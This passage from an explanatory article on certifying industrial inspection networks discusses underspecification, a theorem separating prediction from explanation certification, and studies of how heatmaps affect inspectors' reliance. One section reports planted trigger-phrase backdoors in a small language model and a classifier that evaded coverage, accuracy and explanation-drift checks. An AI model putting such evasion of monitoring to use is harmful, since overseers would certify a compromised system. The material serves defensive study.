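Scorzato's argument is stronger when new parts differ from the tested ones. An engineer who knows that a gauge rejects every part wider than 20 mm can predict how it will treat a red part without testing one. Nobody can predict this from the millions of parameters in a network. Using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, as Cynthia Rudin advises, would avoid this problem if such a model can detect the defects.

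Scorzato also accepts that a model's reliability matters less when something else checks its output. In inspection, this applies to rejected parts that a person re-examines, but not to parts the network passes.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Scorzato's first step has a practical counterpart called underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that score equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the starting settings. The researchers then tested all 50 on ordinary and altered images:

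| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Brightened | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of 50 networks should differ by about half a point on ordinary images and 11 points on pixelated ones. With 50,000 images and independent errors, the choice of test images would produce a standard deviation of at most 0.2 points, which is too small to explain the larger spread. A network's score on ordinary images was also a poor guide to its score on altered ones.

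With underspecification, several rules fit the training data, and the random seed helps determine which one a network learns. This differs from a shortcut that the training data make every network learn, such as the oil on the cracked castings.

More training data did not remove the problem. D'Amour and colleagues also tested 30 copies of a larger network first trained on about 300 million images. The copies averaged 86.2% accuracy on ordinary images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, but the standard deviation rose to 1.9 points on images with altered contrast.

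A test with eye scans more closely resembles a factory replacing a camera. The researchers trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random starting settings, and tested them on scans from a camera type not used in training. AUROC varied more between networks on these scans than on the standard test set, and the smaller number of new scans did not fully explain the difference. Two of the networks had similar calibration on all four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one.

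Later work qualifies these results. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) finds that much of the difference in test scores between networks trained with different random seeds comes from the limited number of test examples. The networks would perform almost equally well on unlimited similar data, although the language model BERT-Large was an exception. A factory that trains five copies and picks the one with two fewer misses may therefore gain nothing. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that, in medical imaging, differences between seeds increase the evidence needed to claim that one model is better than another.

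Selecting a good random seed can work on some datasets but not others. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often a mathematical proof could guarantee that small changes to an image would not alter a network's output. On handwritten digits, the networks' results on two test sets correlated at 0.966 or higher. On another dataset, Mars Frost, the correlation was as low as 0.311, so a network that did well on the first test set often did not do well on the second.

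Underspecification is a reason not to rely on a single test score, but it doesn't show that engineers must look inside the network, because D'Amour and colleagues found these differences by testing outputs. They recommend stress tests, which check a network on inputs chosen to represent particular difficulties. A factory might use photographs taken under a dimmed lamp or from a slightly moved camera. Engineers have to repeat stress tests after retraining, as they do ordinary tests.

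Success in one stress test is often weak evidence of success in another, so engineers need to know which ones to run, as they did with the resizing fault. D'Amour and colleagues, for example, suspected that models for predicting kidney injury relied on when hospitals ordered blood tests. When they changed the recorded times and removed some of the tests, the models' performance fell by different amounts. A model trained without the time of day did not have this dependence and did just as well on ordinary data.

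### The separation theorem

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, go further. They prove that two models can be identical in every ordinary test of their predictions and still behave differently in use. The proof has six steps:

1. Let P be the distribution of the data used for testing. A "prediction-side certificate" is any measure that depends only on the inputs, correct labels and model outputs under P. Accuracy, recall, calibration and conformal coverage are all examples.
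2. Suppose that one input, v, is always zero under P.
3. Take two models that are identical except that the second adds W × v to its score.
4. Since v is always zero, the models give the same output for every test case. Every prediction-side certificate is therefore the same for both.
5. The gradient of the score with respect to v is 0 in the first model and W in the second. An explanation based on gradients can therefore distinguish them.
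6. In use, v is sometimes not zero. If W is large enough, the second model then makes errors that the first does not.

A model with two inputs shows how this works. Let x be the darkness of the darkest mark on a casting and v the amount of blue light falling on it. There was no blue light during testing. Both models reject a part if its score is above 0:

Model A: score = x − 1

Model B: score = x − 1 − 3v

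| Part | x | v | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, test lighting | 0.4 | 0 | −0.6, pass | −0.6, pass |
| Cracked, test lighting | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5, reject | 0.5, reject |
| Cracked, blue light | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5, reject | −2.5, pass |

Testing any number of parts without blue light would not distinguish the models, but their gradients differ. Model A's gradient is (1, 0) and model B's is (1, −3). Shakhovska and colleagues compare the sizes of the gradients' components using cosine similarity, where 1 means the components are in the same proportions. For these models, the cosine is 1 ÷ √10, or about 0.32.

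They checked the theorem on artificial data by adding an input that stayed at zero during testing and giving it a weight of 8 in one of two models. Both models were 82.4% accurate in testing, but the altered model's accuracy fell to 40.9% when the extra input became active. They also proved a version of the theorem for inputs that vary only slightly during testing.

The theorem shows that such pairs exist, but the paper acknowledges that it doesn't show they are common. An attacker could create one by planting a hidden trigger, but one could also arise by accident. Suppose a network receives readings from 50 sensors, and the leak sensor reads zero throughout training. Training changes the weights on an input in proportion to that input's value, so the leak sensor's weights keep their random starting values unless the training method shrinks all weights. This is an extreme case of underspecification.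 Random starting weights are usually small, though, so the error when the sensor gives a nonzero reading would probably be smaller than in the constructed example.

### What the theorem leaves open

An engineer could expose model B's flaw without looking inside it, by switching on a blue lamp and inspecting one cracked part. The theorem does not cover this stress test because its input does not come from P. The engineer could also measure the gradient from outside. Raising v from 0 to 0.1 lowers model B's score by 0.3, so the gradient is −3.

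Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that certifying a model against this kind of fault before use requires access to its internals, which some commercial services don't provide. This is true only if the tests use only data from P, but customers can usually send these services any image, including one with blue light.

The theorem also does not cover monitoring a model in use, as the paper acknowledges. A simple alarm that sounds whenever v is not zero would detect the blue light, but would not show whether the light affects the model's output.

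Gradients can miss the fault too. Consider a third model:

Model C: score = x − 1 − 6 × max(0, v − ½)

When v is 0, the last term and its gradient are both 0, so model C has the same outputs and gradients as model A on the test data. When v is 1, the last term lowers the score by 3, so model C passes the cracked part, as model B does. Such thresholds are common because most image networks contain ReLU neurons, which work the same way.

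The paper does not discuss this case. Its supplementary proof averages gradients over a reference distribution in which every input varies. If that distribution includes values of v above ½, the gradients will reveal the fault in model C. But running the model on the same data would also reveal it, because the scores would differ from those of model A. An explanation therefore has no advantage over testing for model C, though it does for model B, where the gradient at v = 0 contains information that the outputs at v = 0 do not.

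One of the paper's experiments shows the same limitation. Shakhovska and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to classify messages and planted a trigger phrase in some of the training examples. When 20% of the training examples in one class contained the phrase, adding it to new messages made the model give the attacker's chosen label 99% of the time, compared with 39% for a model trained without it. Conformal coverage, the share of cases where the conformal set contains the correct label, stayed between 88% and 90% on clean messages. Explanations computed on clean messages did not reveal the trigger either. The researchers call this a boundary case and say the theorem does not guarantee that every explanation will reveal every hidden fault.

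The theorem therefore supports a narrower claim than the paper's title makes. Tests on normal data can't show how a model responds to something that never occurs in those data, and explanations computed on the same data may not show it either. Reading the weights would reveal the threshold in model C, but in a large network an engineer would have to recognise the relevant weights among millions.

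### The competence envelope

Shakhovska and colleagues propose certifying predictions and explanations together. Their "competence envelope" is the range of operating conditions in which both meet a set standard. In the experiments, conformal coverage must be at least 88%, and the explanation must not drift too far from a reference:

S = 1 − cosine of the angle between the current and reference explanations

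S must be at most 0.20. Here, an explanation is a list of how much the model uses each input overall, not a heatmap for one image.

The main experiment used 30,066 messages from eleven Telegram channels that report on war. A simple linear model predicted from a message's text whether readers would forward it often or rarely. The researchers trained it on between 300 and 4,000 messages from January 2026 and tested it on messages from January to May:

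| Training messages | Test month | Coverage | S | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | January | 95.3% | 0.13 | 86.7% |
| 4,000 | May | 81.0% | 0.13 | 66.3% |
| 300 | January | 90.6% | 0.33 | 72.4% |
| 300 | May | 84.3% | 0.33 | 61.0% |

Only the first row is inside the envelope. Coverage fell as the news changed, while S was higher when training data were scarce. The researchers conclude that each measure detects a failure that the other misses. They found the same pattern in 36,642 Reddit posts about climate.

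The design of the experiment partly explains this result. S compares the weights of a model trained on January messages with reference weights. The test month does not affect those weights, so S could not have changed between January and May. In a factory, a new lamp would not change this version of S until someone retrained the network. S was also not needed to detect the shortage of training data, since accuracy in January was 14 points lower with 300 messages than with 4,000.

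When the researchers compressed a model by deleting the smallest 70% of its weights, S rose to 0.26, above its limit, while coverage was still 88%. Coverage fell below its limit only when they deleted 85%. S therefore gave an earlier warning, but that warning might be a false alarm if the model still performs well enough with 70% of its weights deleted.

The strongest evidence for checking explanations comes from another attack. The researchers planted a rare phrase in up to 80% of the often-forwarded training messages. Adding the phrase to rarely forwarded messages then made the model classify 88% of them as often forwarded, up from 28%. Accuracy on validation data containing the planted phrase rose from 73% to 89%, and coverage stayed at 90%, so neither measure showed a problem. S rose from 0.10 to 0.18 and correlated with the attack's success (0.79), but it stayed below the limit of 0.20,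 so the compromised model would have qualified for certification under the envelope. To detect the attack, engineers would have needed a stricter limit or an alarm for a rising S.

### A monitor that needs no labels

The paper also describes a monitor for models in use. It combines three signals that don't require correct labels: how much the inputs have changed, how much the explanation has changed, and how uncertain the model is. Shakhovska and colleagues trained one model on Reddit posts from 2019 and compared the monitor's output with the model's error rate in each year up to 2023. The rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 means the two rankings of the years are identical. For a Telegram model followed from January to May, it was 0.60.

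Each of these correlations rests on only five points. A random ordering of five points would reach 0.90 about 4% of the time and 0.60 about 17% of the time. The error rate rose in every period in both experiments, so the time since training alone would have given a correlation of 1. The comparison covers four years and pairs each year's signal with that year's errors, although the paper describes the monitor as anticipating errors up to six years ahead. The monitor could warn of errors before labels arrive, but the experiment does not show that it can forecast them.

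It is also unclear how much the explanations contributed. The supplementary table behind these correlations lists only the model's average uncertainty, which is 1 minus its confidence. In a separate analysis of the Telegram data, measures of predictions alone accounted for 74.8% of the variation in error, and adding the explanation measure raised this to 75.5%. The increase was larger on the Reddit data, from 56.9% to 67.2%.

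The researchers then used the monitor to decide which cases the model should leave to a person. On Reddit, the error rate fell from 32.4% to 23.4%, the 28% reduction that the paper highlights, when the model answered only the half of cases with the lowest estimated risk. On Telegram, answering half the cases reduced the error rate from 29.2% to 18.9%. A factory would need people to review half its parts to get a similar reduction. These results also don't show whether referring the half of cases on which the model was least confident would have worked just as well.

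A related method, which gives less weight to a source whose data have drifted from their normal state, may be more useful to factories that combine a camera with another sensor. Researchers tested it on a system that used the text of Reddit posts and information about their authors and communities. When they corrupted the text, the method had an error rate of 30.9%, compared with 45.0% when confidence alone determined the weights. With uncorrupted data, its error rate was slightly higher than that of confidence alone, at 25.4% compared with 22.7%. The method uses changes in the inputs and the model's confidence, but no explanations.

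## Whether explanations help inspectors rely on the right predictions

Referring doubtful parts to an inspector helps only if the inspector corrects the network's errors and leaves its correct outputs alone. Heatmaps are meant to make this easier, and researchers have tested whether they do with factory workers, radiologists and students.

### How to measure appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance, that is, on whether people follow correct outputs and overrule wrong ones. Ten of them looked only at final decisions, counting an accepted wrong output as over-reliance and a rejected correct one as under-reliance. Another ten used a method that Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Participants judge each case alone, then see the system's output and may change their minds. The researchers then calculate two shares:

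- Relative AI reliance = wrong first judgements that the person corrects ÷ all cases where the first judgement was wrong and the output right
- Relative self-reliance = right first judgements that the person keeps ÷ all cases where the first judgement was right and the output wrong

Suppose an inspector judges 100 boards and the system is right about 90 of them. On 12 boards the inspector is initially wrong and the system is right. The inspector switches to the system's answer on 9 of these, so relative AI reliance is 75%. On 8 boards the inspector is initially right and the system is wrong. The inspector keeps the original answer on 6 of these, so relative self-reliance is also 75%. They agree on the other 80 boards, but both are wrong on two of them. A measure based only on final decisions would count these two shared errors as over-reliance, although the system did not change the inspector's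 mind. The final decisions are right on 93 boards, compared with 86 for the inspector alone and 90 for the system alone.

A questionnaire about trust can't replace these measurements. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may trust a system highly because it agrees with them. An inspector who comes to trust the system more will probably accept more of its outputs, but the additional ones may be wrong.

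### Circuit boards at Siemens

The best industrial evidence comes from the Siemens experiment in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, by Julian Senoner and colleagues. In 2021, 48 workers at a factory in Zug, Switzerland, each judged 200 photographs of circuit boards. Twenty-eight of the boards had defects, such as a missing component. Every worker saw a photograph of a good board for comparison and an AI quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told them that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong. Twenty-six workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of suspected defects. Both groups saw the same scores.

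Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective boards that workers rejected and the share of good boards that they passed. The last row of the table is calculated from the published rates.

| | System alone | Workers with score | Workers with score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defective boards caught | 92.9% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Correct predictions followed | – | 93.5% | 98.6% |
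| Wrong predictions overruled | – | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Errors per 200 boards | 5 | about 13 | about 3 |

Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 12.0. Workers with heatmaps and workers without them both took about five seconds per board.

On average, workers who saw only the score each corrected about four of the system's five errors but overruled 13 of its 195 correct predictions. Without heatmaps, the factory would therefore have made fewer errors by acting on the score alone than by letting workers overrule the system.

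Workers with heatmaps did slightly better than the system, and 19 of the 26 workers beat it. They caught as many defects as the system and rejected fewer good boards. Since they recognised nearly all the defects that the system had missed, they must have passed about two of the 26 defects that it had correctly flagged. A second check on every flagged board that a worker wants to pass might recover these. It would cover only about five boards per worker, because the workers also passed nearly all of the system's three false alarms.

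The figures for wrong predictions come from only five photographs, three false alarms and two misses, which every worker judged. Workers with heatmaps overruled the system in 126 of 130 cases, and workers without them in 95 of 110. Five other errors might have been much harder to spot. Defects were also more common than in the workers' normal job, at 14% of boards, which may have kept them more alert.

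The workers saw the score and the board at the same time, so the experiment can't measure relative self-reliance. A worker who appeared to overrule the system may have seen the defect and ignored the score.

### Explanation or pointer

According to the supplement, Senoner and colleagues' system at Siemens was a program that calculates the structural similarity between each photograph and photographs of good boards, not a deep network. The heatmap colours the places where the board differs from the good ones. There was little hidden reasoning to explain, but the heatmap showed workers where to look, and they could check that place against the photograph of a good board.

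Senoner and colleagues expected heatmaps to help because experts can compare an explanation with what they know about the product. If that were the main reason, people who know nothing about circuit boards should benefit much less. The researchers repeated the task with 430 people recruited online:

| Help given | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 72.4% |
| Score | 81.4% |
| Score and heatmap | 87.6% |

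The heatmap added 6.3 points, not much less than the 7.7 it added for factory workers, so most of the benefit seems to come from pointing at the defect. A firmer test would need another group who saw a marker that a person had placed independently of the system's calculation.

A network may use a shortcut, such as rejecting cracked castings because they are oily. A faithful heatmap would then mark the oil. That would help an engineer looking for faults in the network, but an inspector using the heatmap to find the crack would look in the wrong place.

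### Radiologists and chest X-rays

In a parallel experiment, 113 American radiologists each examined 50 chest X-rays, seven of which showed a lung lesion. This time the system was a deep network, DenseNet121, and the heatmaps came from Grad-CAM.

| | System alone | Radiologists with score | Radiologists with score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 82.2% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Lesions recognised | 71.4% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
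| Healthy X-rays cleared | 93.0% | 67.8% | 77.2% |
| Correct predictions followed | – | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | – | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Heatmaps again improved balanced accuracy, because radiologists with heatmaps agreed with the system more often and 45 of its 50 predictions were correct. The heatmaps did not help them tell right predictions from wrong ones, and they also agreed more often when the system was wrong. On average, each radiologist followed about four more correct predictions and about 0.3 more wrong ones.

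The drop in overruled predictions, from 57.7% to 50.8%, could be due to chance, since it again depends on five images. A real drop would be easy to explain, because an inspector can compare a highlighted component with the same component on a good board, while healthy chests differ too much for such a comparison. Chapagai and colleagues also found that heatmaps for false alarms on X-rays look about as plausible as those for correct findings.

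### Misplaced highlights in a chocolate factory

Real systems make errors too rarely and unpredictably for researchers to study how each kind affects an inspector. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control*, Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld (2023) therefore simulated the system and placed the highlights by hand. In each of two experiments, 30 people from a university's participant pool looked for faults in pictures of chocolate moulds. Each mould held 81 bars, and at most one bar had a small fault, such as a fracture or an air bubble.

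Before each picture, participants read a message stating whether the system had found the chocolate faulty or okay. They then had five seconds to decide. In half the trials, a red box also marked the supposed fault whenever the message was "faulty". In one trial in ten, the message was right but the box surrounded an undamaged bar, while the real fault was somewhere else. The table shows how often participants decided wrongly. The second experiment used only fractures, the hardest fault to see.

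| What the system did | Experiment 1, no box → box | Experiment 2, no box → box |
|---|---|---|
| Found the fault and marked it | 19.3% → 5.0% | 32.7% → 1.9% |
| Found the fault but marked a sound bar | 17.2% → 27.4% | 29.3% → 54.1% |
| Missed the fault (no box) | 23.3% → 25.9% | 43.1% → 50.9% |
| Raised a false alarm | 7.9% → 8.1% | 9.5% → 6.7% |
| Correctly passed the mould (no box) | 1.9% → 1.1% | 2.8% → 2.2% |

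Correct boxes greatly reduced errors, and misplaced ones greatly increased them. The other differences were not statistically significant. Over all trials, boxes reduced errors from 14.3% to 8.7% in the first experiment and from 24.3% to 12.5% in the second. Someone who always repeated the system's message would have been wrong 20% of the time, so participants without boxes in the second, harder experiment did worse than the message alone, as did the Siemens workers without heatmaps.

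An eye tracker recorded where the participants looked. When a box was misplaced in the second experiment, they searched the rest of the mould for 1.6 seconds on average, compared with 2.6 seconds when there was no box. They looked at the actual fault in 54% of these trials instead of 75%. They did not decide faster, because they spent the saved time looking at the box.

Müller and colleagues conclude that participants checked the marked bar, saw that it was sound and decided that the system had raised a false alarm. This is a good strategy when the alarm is false. In the second experiment, participants dealt with false alarms a second faster with boxes than without, and made no more errors. But the marked bar is also sound when the box is misplaced, so participants cannot tell the two cases apart until they find the fault.

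Participants overruled a correct warning because the box that explained it was in the wrong place. They relied too much on the box, which they took to show all the evidence the system had. This differs from over-reliance in the usual sense, because participants who blindly accepted the warning would have been right. With a misplaced box, they overlooked the fault about as often as when the system gave no warning, so the box cancelled the benefit of a correct warning.

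Participants differed widely. Most searched the rest of the mould, and few gave up almost at once. Müller and colleagues also cite research in which computer markings on mammograms helped weaker readers but made the best readers worse. A tool can therefore improve inspectors' average performance while making a factory's best inspectors worse.

### Why the Siemens and chocolate results differ

Both studies found that highlights reduced errors overall. They differ mainly in how often and in what way the system was wrong. The Siemens system was wrong on 2.5% of the boards. Its heatmap came from the same comparison as its score, so a low score and a highlight in an unrelated place would rarely occur together. The chocolate system gave a wrong verdict or a misplaced box in 30% of trials.

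The chocolate results allow a rough estimate of what share of misplaced boxes a factory can tolerate. In the second experiment, a correct box lowered the error rate by 30.8 percentage points and a misplaced one raised it by 24.8. If these effects held, boxes on faulty moulds would prevent more errors than they caused as long as fewer than about 55% were misplaced. The same calculation for the first experiment gives 58%. But the effects would probably change with the share of misplaced boxes. Müller and colleagues report, citing earlier studies, that people depend more on markings that are usually right, so each rare mistake does more damage.

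Some heatmaps would not meet even this generous limit, such as the Grad-CAM blobs that Jia and colleagues found for two accurate wafer networks. An inspector using them would usually see a correct verdict with a misplaced highlight, the combination that did the harm in the chocolate experiments. Before showing heatmaps to inspectors, a factory should measure how often the heatmaps cover the defect on parts the network correctly rejects.

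The two groups of participants also differed. The Siemens workers had 13.8 years of experience on average, while the chocolate participants were mostly students and saw faults in two thirds of the moulds. These differences could affect the size of the benefit or harm, but the eye-tracking data suggest that people search less after seeing a highlight even when they understand the product.

### Explanations written by a language model

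Heatmaps and charts can be hard to read, so some developers add a written explanation. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested such text written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model that can also read images. They showed 128 people seven explanations, including a heatmap of a circuit board from the Siemens study, with and without the text. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood the model and how much they trusted its prediction. The text raised reported understanding by 0.35 points and reported trust by 0.26, from 3.76 to 4.01.

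This does not show that the text led participants to trust correct predictions more and wrong ones less. The study did not compare the two, and participants never had to accept or reject a prediction. If the text raised trust by 0.26 points whether the prediction was right or wrong, an inspector would be no better at telling right from wrong predictions and might overrule fewer errors.

The text may also sound convincing whether or not the prediction is right. The language model received a picture of the explanation and some background information, but it did not examine the model that made the prediction. If a heatmap marked the wrong component, the text would probably describe that component just as fluently. Participants also read, in the text for the circuit board, that heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That result supports the use of heatmaps in general,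 but it is not evidence of whether this board is defective.

Nearly all of the gain in trust was associated with the gain in reported understanding. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that people may have understood the model better or only felt that they did, and recommend testing whether users can detect errors. It would also help to run Jacovi and colleagues' test, which checks whether trust falls when the model gets worse.

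### What reviews find

In a 2022 meta-analysis of studies from other fields, Max Schemmer and colleagues found that people made better decisions with AI predictions and explanations than they did alone, but no better than with the predictions only. The Siemens result is therefore unusually favourable, perhaps because boards are easy to compare with a good example.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of medical studies, counts 87 comparisons between people working alone and people working with AI. AI help improved results in 76 of them, while explanations and displays of uncertainty had both good and bad effects. But people can do better with AI help and still do worse than the AI alone. In the circuit-board task, online participants gained 15 points from the score and heatmap together and still finished 8 points below the system alone.

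People add so little partly because they rarely know better than the system when it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared people with GPT-5-mini, a small language model from 2025, on questions about facts, long texts and deception. The model was wrong and most people right on only 8.9% of questions. On questions where the model had low confidence, showing people its two likeliest answers with explanations raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points on those the model got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it got wrong, a rise that could be due to chance. Like the radiologists, people gained mostly by following the model more often when it was right.

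### Remedies for over-reliance

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies into those that make people weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. Raees and Papangelis' review of experiments supports the first kind. Requiring extra effort or offering a second opinion improved reliance, while explanations based on examples or important features, and displays of the system's uncertainty, had no clear effect. Each of these findings comes from only a few experiments, and 20 of the 22 experiments tested people without relevant expertise.

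The best-known technique of this kind is cognitive forcing, such as asking people to decide before they see the system's output. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. A factory that chose its inspection software by asking inspectors which version they liked or trusted could easily choose one that does less to prevent over-reliance.

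Evidence on showing users a system's confidence is less consistent. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), participants who saw the system's confidence became better at following it when it was right and rejecting it when it was wrong, while written explanations made little difference.

Training may help too. In *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), people searched video games for visual defects, a task fairly close to inspection. AI help made them more accurate, but the AI's errors misled them. Giving them detailed information about the defects reduced some of this harm, although the same information without AI help brought no significant improvement. For chocolate moulds, Müller and colleagues suggest telling users that a correct verdict can come with a wrong explanation, but they did not test this.

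*Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that written arguments for the system's answer tend to cause over-reliance, and suggests showing them mainly when a user's trust is low. This requires estimating each inspector's trust during the shift, which is harder than obtaining a first judgement.

Asking for a first judgement also helps with misplaced highlights, because the inspector searches the whole part before a highlight can end the search. The highlight can then still reveal a defect that the inspector overlooked. On the example line, plain Δ-IoU would refer 716 parts a day, and an extra judgement on each would take about an hour in total at the Siemens workers' pace of five seconds per board. These judgements would also give the factory the data to calculate relative self-reliance, if it mixes in enough parts of known quality that the network gets wrong. The number used in the Siemens experiment,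 five, would be too few.
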